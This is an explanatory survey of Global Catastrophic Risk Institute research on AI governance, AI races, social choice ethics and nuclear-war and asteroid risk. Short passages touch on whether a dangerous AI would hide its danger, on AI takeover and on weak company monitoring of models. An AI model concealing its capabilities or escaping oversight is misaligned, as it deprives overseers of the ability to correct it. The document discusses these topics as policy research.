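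He listed four ways to correct misinformation: build and publicize expert consensus, address people's motives for believing a claim, warn them before they hear it, and explain in detail why it is wrong. He also advised against simply announcing that a claim is false, because repeating the claim might reinforce it. Psychologists have since found this "backfire effect" to be less common than they once thought, so his advice now looks too cautious.

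Baum's definition of misinformation is a bigger problem. It includes unresolved claims that later prove false. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether a dangerous AI would give itself away, so one of them would count as misinformed. Attacking people's reputations for such errors would discourage the debate that could settle the question. Baum mostly avoided this by concentrating on clear cases, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that he knew of no projects to build AGI, though GCRI had counted 45.

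Some critics suspect that AI companies do the opposite and exaggerate the danger. Warning that AI might take over the world makes a company's product sound powerful, which could attract buyers, and strict rules could hurt smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to capture its regulators. Baum anticipated a version of this in 2018, when he wrote that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their environmental work.

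The lobbying of 2025-2026 does not fit either theory well. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with over $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against a patchwork of state AI laws. It talked mostly about innovation, jobs and competition with China, and put less emphasis on doubts about the science.

Anthropic, by contrast, warned of catastrophe and asked for regulation. But the bill it circulated in Congress in 2026 would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that safety advocates found the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A company trying to scare legislators into strict rules would be unlikely to propose such a bill. The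 bill is closer to Baum's first worry, because it puts a heavy burden of proof on the regulator. Baum had warned that it might be too late by the time anyone could prove superintelligence catastrophic. Lobbying records cannot show whether the warnings also help sales.

### Who can influence an AI company

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) looks at nine kinds of actor that can change how a company handles AI.

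| Actor | Main means of influence | A case from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Policies, review processes, training, pay | OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in phases, citing possible misuse |
| Workers | Design choices, protests, leaks | Over 3,000 Google employees opposed a military drone project |
| Investors | Shareholder votes, board seats, selling shares | Two resolutions on Amazon's facial recognition failed |
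| Partners and competitors | Contract terms, insurance, example | Amazon and Microsoft followed IBM in halting sales of facial recognition to police |
| Industry consortia | Shared best practices and standards | The Partnership on AI worked on guidance for publishing risky research |
| Nonprofits | Research and advocacy | The American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against Amazon's sales |
| The public | Purchases, votes, protests | Protests in 2020 turned opinion against police use of facial recognition |
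| The media | Investigation and publicity | Gizmodo revealed the Google drone project |
| Governments | Regulation, liability, purchasing | The European Commission proposed an AI Act |

The actors were most effective in combination. Google left the drone project, Project Maven, after a leak, press coverage and an open letter from staff. Letters alone failed the same year at Microsoft, over a military cloud contract, and at Amazon, over facial recognition. Amazon changed course in 2020, after mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd and after IBM had acted. The earlier campaigns may have helped, but the case does not show how much each actor contributed. The examples were partly a convenience sample, according to the paper. GCRI later corrected the paper's claim that corporate AI researchers publish more than academic ones; they publish substantially less.

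Workers had power because AI talent was scarce, and Cihon, Schuett and Baum expected that power to fade if the supply of skilled people caught up with demand. They did not discuss AI doing some of the work itself. If Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, as the company estimates, a staff walkout may matter less.

Board Agenda reported a more basic objection from the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who argues that corporate governance cannot handle catastrophic risk because once an AI is uncontrollable, it is too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He wants governments to handle that risk instead. Cihon, Schuett and Baum also gave governments a large role, but pointed out that laws lag behind technology and that others have to act in the meantime.

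### Certification and the auditors of 2026

All these actors need to know what a company is doing, but the company knows far more than they do, which economists call an information asymmetry. Cihon and colleagues distinguished two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect a "credence attribute", such as bias, only by collecting a lot of data. They need inside information to detect a "Potemkin attribute", such as whether a company tested its system thoroughly before release.

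A certifier can check both and publish the result, which also gives the company a reason to improve. Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have good practices and that those practices were associated with better environmental performance.

Certification can fail because the certificate is inaccurate, so that a company gets the label without meeting the criteria, or because the criteria do not serve their purpose. For instance, a rule requiring a particular dataset for its demographic diversity could hold developers back once a better one exists. Cihon and colleagues rated seven existing or proposed programs with both failures in mind. They thought self-certification was easy to set up but likely to be inaccurate, because of the conflict of interest. They expected outside certification of whole organizations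 to be much more accurate. The ratings are rough judgments. For outside certification of AI systems, accuracy is medium in the text but high in the summary table. The programs had little track record, and nobody had applied to the one Malta opened for AI systems in 2020.

A larger trial is about to start. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. This resembles the outside certification of organizations that Cihon and colleagues rated highly, though they said that assessors should be qualified and independent, gather their own evidence and repeat their assessments, and that failing one should have serious consequences for the company.

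The new arrangement only partly meets these conditions. The auditors come from outside, but the companies hire them and the commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so a company may choose its auditor before it knows what standards will apply. Auditors' access to unpublished information will matter a great deal. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, examples missing from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

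### Races and lessons from other risks

Auditors examine one company at a time, but a race between AGI projects involves all of them. GCRI's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a 2021 review by Robert de Neufville and Baum of how groups succeed or fail at shared goals. Cooperation is easier when individual and collective interests align, as when all companies gain from a common platform. Races may bring benefits sooner, but they become dangerous when a company's interest in speed conflicts with everyone's interest in safety.

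The outcome of a race depends heavily on what kind of race it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two companies can each be careful or rush. With invented payoffs, each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up worse off than if they had both been careful.

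Now suppose that if either company rushes, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Rushing against a careful rival is then worth 4 × (1 − p), which is less than 3 if p is above 25%. In that case, each company would rather be careful, provided it trusts the other to be careful too.

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects the usual comparison. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Root (2026) found that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. But companies will cooperate only if they believe in the danger. An executive who puts p at 10% would still rush, so a campaign that led executives to doubt the danger could turn a problem of trust back into a prisoner's dilemma.

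De Neufville and Baum considered government regulation, private markets and self-organization by the community as solutions. They thought none would be enough alone and recommended combining them. How open developers are about their technology also matters, because companies have difficulty trusting rivals they cannot observe.

GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* describes a book chapter in which Baum, de Neufville, Barrett and Gary Ackerman looked for precedents in biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. They concluded that the severity of a risk may not be enough to make people act. People's incentives and culture affect how they see a risk, especially when its size is uncertain, and wider political conditions affect what they do about it. Success often also depends on support from those who stand to lose.

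Global warming is probably a better guide to AI than asteroids are, because no powerful industry profits from asteroids. The asteroid case is still encouraging, since policymakers learned to take seriously a risk that people had once laughed at. The lesson about potential losers is a reason to seek agreements that companies will sign, such as the one on auditors. However, companies whose consent is required can also hold out for weaker terms.

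### Whose ethics an AI should follow

Social choice ethics, a popular answer to the question of what values to build into an AI, holds that AI should follow the combined ethical views of a society. It appeals to designers who do not want to impose their own morality. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Baum argued that they cannot avoid doing so this way, because a society has no single combined view until someone chooses whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

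Suppose an AI manages land for a town of 60 people and has to decide whether to drain a wetland for farming. The townspeople favor draining by 35 to 25. But draining would worsen floods for another 20 people who live downstream, and all of them oppose it. If the AI counts them too, the result is 45 to 35 against draining, so the decision depends on whose views it counts.

The other two choices can matter just as much. If each of the 35 supporters in the town would gain one unit of well-being and each of the 25 opponents would lose three, the total is 35 − 75 = −40, so an AI that adds up gains and losses would leave the wetland alone even if only the town counts. The result can also depend on how views are measured, since people may give one answer in a quick poll and another after a week of study. One proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have AI follow what people would want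 if they knew more and thought more clearly, rather than what they say now.

Designers cannot leave all these decisions to the AI. It could hold a vote on who should have a vote, but someone would first have to decide who could take part. Baum added that other approaches to ethics face similar questions, such as whether to count future generations, and he considered these questions more important than whether to use social choice.

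Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project faced these choices in 2023, when they asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. They counted the views of American adults, measured those views through votes on short statements, and favored statements with support across opinion groups. Each choice is defensible, but the process excluded chatbot users in other countries. Supporters of social choice can fairly reply that democracies make the same imperfect choices, and that a flawed public process may still be better than a company deciding alone.

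Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) examines how people could rig the process. In the wetland example, a farming company could lobby to exclude the people downstream. Or it could let everyone vote but mislead six of the 45 opponents, which would change the result to 41 to 39 in favor of draining. Either way, the AI would follow its instructions faithfully and still serve the company. Designers therefore need to protect the public debate as well as the software. They also have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, which people already disagree about in elections.

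### Nonhumans and sustainability

In *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Andrea Owe and Baum examined academic research, statements of AI ethics principles and a selection of AI projects, and found that attention to nonhumans was limited and inconsistent. The main exception was research on whether AI systems themselves have moral status. Owe and Baum argued that the field should value at least some nonhumans for their own sake, but they did not say which ones or how to weigh them against humans. Valuing nonhumans this way could mean changing the wording of ethics principles, choosing different projects or counting the harm from an AI system's energy use.

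*The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found a similar bias in work on AI and sustainability, most of which was about preserving the environment for human benefit. The paper called for including nonhumans and the distant future. In a separate 2019 survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, Anna Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14, compared with 73 for transparency.

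Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, defended a more human-centered approach in *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person* (2025). He argued that AI systems that seem conscious would lead people to campaign for AI rights and would distort moral priorities. But he also wanted to protect animals and the natural environment, so he disagrees with Owe and Baum more about how to treat machines than about protecting nature.

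Defenders of human-centered ethics can also argue that the interests of nonhumans are hard to measure. Animals cannot say what they want, so a person has to speak for them and may present personal opinions as the animals' interests. Societies let adults speak for infants, who also cannot vote or explain what they want. But people know much more about what an infant needs than about what, if anything, an AI system needs, so the objection is much stronger for AI systems than for animals.

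## Nuclear war, other hazards and the long-term future

GCRI meant its AI research to be one part of a larger study. Baum (2015) presented the integrated assessment as the institute's new flagship project. It puts all global catastrophic risks into one framework. Someone deciding how to prevent catastrophe needs to know how much each possible measure would achieve and whether a measure against one risk would make another worse, not just how dangerous AI or nuclear war is.

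### The integrated assessment

The project starts from four questions, which Baum and Barrett (2018) set out in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*: what the risks are, how big they are, which actions can reduce them, and by how much. The answers go into a measure of cost-effectiveness:

E = X × (P₀ − P₁) / C

Here P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, P₁ is the probability with it, C is the cost, and X is the severity of a catastrophe. X drops out of a comparison between two actions, which is convenient because the loss of humanity's whole future might be astronomically large. But the formula therefore treats a catastrophe from which people recover as no better than extinction, a limitation Baum and Barrett acknowledged.

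Suppose a funder has $10 million. One project would cost the full amount and cut the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Two smaller projects would cost $6 million and $4 million and cut it by 0.7 and 0.4 points. If their effects add up, the smaller projects are the better choice, at 1.1 points. But if both stockpile food, they may overlap and achieve only 0.8 points together, which makes the large project better. Because of such interactions, Baum and Barrett rephrased their questions to ask about systems of risks and suites of actions.

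GCRI's main argument against studying risks one at a time is that a single action can affect several of them. Nuclear war, a large asteroid and a volcanic eruption can all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so food reserves would help survivors of any of them, and a planner doesn't need to know exactly which is most likely. The probabilities matter much more when an action lowers one risk and raises another. For instance, an artificial superintelligence might cause a catastrophe or help prevent others. Whether to launch one therefore depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it, which a specialist in AI alone cannot judge.

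*Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, a talk notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes a project that aims to assess the total risk, its most worrisome parts and the best ways to reduce it. The project also includes talking with the people who could act. If officials would resist a measure, the project counts the effort of persuading them as one of the measure's drawbacks.

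GCRI has done parts of this. Baum and Barrett described their paper as "some initial work". The ASI-PATH model and the main nuclear war model show how catastrophes could happen but contain no overall probabilities, so nobody can use them to add up the risks or rank the options.

### How a nuclear war could start

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every important way one state might attack another with nuclear weapons. They divided 14 scenarios into two branches. In the first, a state knows it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first. In the second, it wrongly believes an attack has begun and launches what it thinks is a retaliation.

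| Route to war | Scenarios | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional first strike | Six: a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis, each escalating deliberately or inadvertently | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Misread nuclear explosion | Four: an unauthorized detonation, a terrorist-built bomb, or an accident at home or abroad | Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to acquire nuclear weapons |
| False alarm | Four: a military exercise, a nonmilitary event, human error or a technical glitch | A US technician's loading of a training tape in 1979 |

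The total rate of nuclear war is then:

λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

The first term is the yearly rate of serious threats multiplied by the probability that one leads to a first strike. The second is the yearly rate of false beliefs about an attack multiplied by the probability that one leads to a launch. For example, if there is one serious threat every ten years with a 2% chance of a strike, and one false belief every 20 years with a 4% chance of a launch, each term is 0.002 and the total is 0.004 a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

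The two terms also help with policy. Keeping missiles ready to launch may deter a deliberate attack, but it leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. The right level of alert depends on which danger is greater.

Baum and colleagues did not estimate the probabilities because they thought doing so would involve too much guesswork. The one nuclear war in the 72-year historical record, World War II, is a poor guide because only one country had nuclear weapons and it did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. The rate of nuclear war also changes with world politics. And if a very large nuclear war had happened, few people might be alive to observe it, so the absence of one in the record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

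They therefore compiled 60 incidents, including World War II, that could serve as evidence about the earlier steps. In one, a Soviet submarine commander may have ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. Some accounts credit another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, with stopping the launch, but others hold that the submarine never came close to firing. Experts also disagree about the record as a whole, with some finding many near misses and others finding none since 1945. The list is more complete for the United States, which is relatively open about its accidents, than for other countries.

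An earlier model by Martin Hellman shows how much this uncertainty matters. He estimated the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to full-scale war between Russia and the United States. As Baum and colleagues recount, he put the rate of initiating events at 0.06 a year and the chance that one becomes a crisis at a third. He used a range of 10% to 50% both for the chance that a crisis leads to the first use of a nuclear weapon and for the chance that this use escalates to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly chance of between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200.

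GCRI describes its models of nuclear war as the most sophisticated anyone has developed. The claim is more convincing for the models' breadth than for their depth. In 2013, Barrett, Baum and a colleague modeled false alarms between the United States and Russia, tracing a warning up the American chain of command to the president. The 2018 model covers far more scenarios, but each in less detail.

### What a nuclear war would do

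In the companion model, *A Model For The Impacts Of Nuclear War*, Baum and Barrett (2018) traced how five effects of a detonation harm people: heat, blast, ionizing radiation, an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics, and people's perceptions of the event. These effects interact. For example, heat starts fires, and the pulse can disable equipment needed to fight them. The total harm depends on how many weapons explode, how powerful they are and where they land.

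The most far-reaching danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight around the world. People far from the war could then starve. Changed perceptions, the least physical of the five effects, could matter for generations because a nuclear attack might make states either more willing to use the weapons again or more determined to abolish them.

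The model organizes these effects but does not show how civilization would fare afterward. In their paper on integrated assessment, Baum and Barrett called the aftermath the largest area of uncertainty in the study of global catastrophic risk. Few researchers have studied it, since most look at causes.

### Winter-safe deterrence and Ukraine

In 2015 Baum proposed "winter-safe deterrence", which would reduce the danger of nuclear winter by moving from large nuclear arsenals to other weapons. Nuclear states keep their weapons largely to deter attack, so they may refuse to disarm unless they have another deterrent. Baum put the safe limit at about 50 nuclear weapons worldwide. The possible substitutes he considered included non-contagious biological weapons, such as anthrax.

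The biological weapons caused most of the controversy. A 1972 treaty bans them, and a plan that gave them a respectable military purpose could weaken a taboo that has helped keep states from building them. Countries that started with anthrax might also develop agents that, unlike anthrax, spread from person to person. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* hosted a debate on the proposal, and the journal *Contemporary Security Policy*, which had published it, ran a symposium. In July 2015 Baum replied that winter-safe deterrence was "a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk". The journal later shortlisted his original article for its annual prize.

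Baum's premise about deterrence is reasonable, but the biological option is hard to defend on practical grounds. Governments would have to abandon a widely accepted ban to adopt it, and they might keep their nuclear weapons anyway. The proposal is stronger if it relies on conventional weapons, though these may be a weaker deterrent.

Baum's more recent work on nuclear war deals with current conflicts. In February 2026 he wrote that the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine may seem low but that there are warning signs that this could change. The earlier fighting in Ukraine was hard to classify under the 2018 model because it had elements of a proxy war, a direct war and a crisis. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, a nuclear-armed state has clearly been one of the main combatants, which is more dangerous under the model than a proxy war.

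Specialists disagree about whether the risk can be quantified. An expert view published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) is that the likelihood of nuclear escalation "cannot be estimated" because there are too few cases. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues instead that estimating the probability of specified events can help in managing escalation. No reliable frequency exists, but leaders have to act on some belief about the risk, and a forecast at least makes that belief explicit enough to criticize.

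Judging whether a risk is rising or falling is less demanding than estimating its precise probability. In *A New Nuclear Age*, Roberts (2026) reported experts' warnings that global nuclear risk was at its highest in decades, after arms treaties had expired.

### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

Nuclear weapons might also prevent a catastrophe by deflecting an asteroid. Baum's *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (2019) is GCRI's most developed analysis of a tradeoff between risks. A deflection program could give governments a reason to keep weapons they might otherwise dismantle, and someone could later use them in a war.

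The benefit of nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids depends on what other methods are available. *The Deflector Selector* (2018), a machine learning study of deflection methods, found that nuclear explosives were the most effective method against every group of asteroids it simulated. But kinetic impactors, spacecraft that ram an asteroid to change its course, did nearly as well against some groups, depending on the asteroids' internal strength. Baum argued that if such methods are also in use, nuclear explosives may be necessary only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are very rare.

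A hypothetical calculation shows why the effect on war matters. Suppose that nuclear deflection lowers the yearly chance of an asteroid catastrophe by one in ten million more than other methods do, and that the yearly chance of nuclear war is one in 200. If both catastrophes are equally bad, the program does net harm once it raises the chance of nuclear war by more than 0.002% of its current level. If the asteroid catastrophe would be a hundred times worse, the threshold is still only 0.2%, which is too small a change in the risk of war for anyone to measure.

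It is also uncertain whether nuclear deflection would raise or lower the total risk. Nuclear weapons could make a great war more destructive, or they could deter one. Baum judged, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase the total risk. He considered the article's framework more valuable than its numbers.

A program would also face practical problems. Palmer (2025) notes that a nuclear test on an asteroid would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and that a failed launch could scatter radioactive material in the atmosphere. Governments may therefore have to rely on an untested method in an emergency. One compromise would be to develop nonnuclear methods first and search for asteroids early enough to use them, which would reduce the need for nuclear explosives without settling the argument about deterrence.

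In a follow-up GCRI paper, *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, Baum argued that planners of asteroid defenses should routinely consider the risk of war. Similar trade-offs arise with nuclear power, which can slow climate change but also help countries acquire nuclear weapons, and with a world government, which might prevent wars but become a tyranny.

### What happens to the survivors

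To compare catastrophes fully, one must also ask what follows them. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2018), a paper by 14 authors that grew out of a workshop Baum led in Gothenburg, describes four classes of future:

- **Status quo:** civilization stays broadly as it is.
- **Catastrophe:** one or more events do it significant harm.
- **Technological transformation:** a radical breakthrough sends it on a fundamentally different course.
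- **Astronomical:** it expands beyond Earth.

The status quo cannot last forever, because the warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. Baum and Barrett distinguish catastrophes that lead to extinction, survival without recovery, and recovery to something like present civilization.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. Baum and Barrett objected that he assumed the survivors would rebuild. If they never did, the long-term loss could be comparable to that from extinction.

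Whether a 1% risk of extinction is a greater long-term threat than a 5% risk of a disaster that kills 99% of people depends on how likely the survivors are to rebuild. If they have a 90% chance, the 5% risk of disaster means a 0.5% risk of permanent collapse, so extinction is the greater threat. If they have a 50% chance, the risk of permanent collapse is 2.5%, and the disaster is the greater threat. The two are about equal at an 80% chance of recovery, if permanent collapse is as bad as extinction and the delay does little harm. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the disaster is the greater threat whatever the chance of recovery, because it is much more likely and kills nearly as many people.

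The ranking thus depends on both ethics and facts about farming or disease. Baum and Barrett assumed that well-being counts equally whenever it occurs, an assumption many people reject. Baum has nonetheless argued that advocates should emphasize what decision-makers already care about instead of theories of the distant future. Stored food, for instance, also helps in ordinary emergencies.

Some GCRI research examines how to improve the survivors' chances. In a paper on the first two years of COVID-19, Baum and Vanessa Adams used China and Western Australia as evidence that a refuge can protect a population during a pandemic. Both places kept close economic ties with the outside world, so their success is encouraging for pandemics but less informative about a catastrophe that stops trade. Earlier work on refuges considered harsher cases, including underground shelters that would have to supply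 their own food and get rid of waste heat.

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, an April 2026 paper in *Futures*, Baum considers what humanity should do if it gains the power to reshape the cosmos. He proposes conserving Earth and its vicinity in roughly their current condition and radically altering the rest in some morally desirable way. Earth is such a tiny part of the cosmos that sparing it would sacrifice little, even for people who want to transform as much as possible. Agreeing on what is morally desirable everywhere else is harder.

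### Climate change, COVID-19 and militaries

Some of GCRI's recent work concerns hazards that people already face. In a 2024 paper on climate change, Baum argued that earlier studies had defined global catastrophic risk too narrowly and that climate change belongs in the category because its effects are so uncertain. Nobody knows how much warming civilization could withstand. Uncertainty is a good reason to take a risk seriously, but it isn't enough to determine how large the risk is or how much money should be spent on it.

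The origin of COVID-19 also matters for prevention. If the virus came from wild animals, that strengthens the case for controls on the wildlife trade, and if it came from research, that strengthens the case for safer laboratories. GCRI and the firm Nemesys Insights asked 168 scientists around the world, including virologists and epidemiologists, how likely each explanation was, and GCRI published the survey in 2024.

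On average, the respondents put the probability of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%. About a fifth thought an accident was more likely. Roughly half saw major gaps in what scientists knew about the origin.

These figures measure expert opinion and are not new evidence about the virus. The scientists who responded may differ from those who did not, and many respondents had probably not studied the origin closely. Virologists may be reluctant to blame their own field, although views were similar across academic backgrounds. Still, even 21% would be a substantial risk for an activity that people can regulate, so the survey supports work on laboratory safety as well as on wildlife.

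Armed forces affect nearly all these hazards. *The Complex Relationship Between Militaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, an August 2026 report by Baum and four colleagues with backgrounds in military affairs and international security, surveys these effects, which extend well beyond war to the development of new technology, environmental damage, activity in outer space and the management of catastrophes. An air force may keep nuclear bombers ready and burn a lot of fuel, but it may also be the only organization able to fly food to survivors. Cutting its budget could therefore reduce some risks and increase others, depending on which of its activities end.
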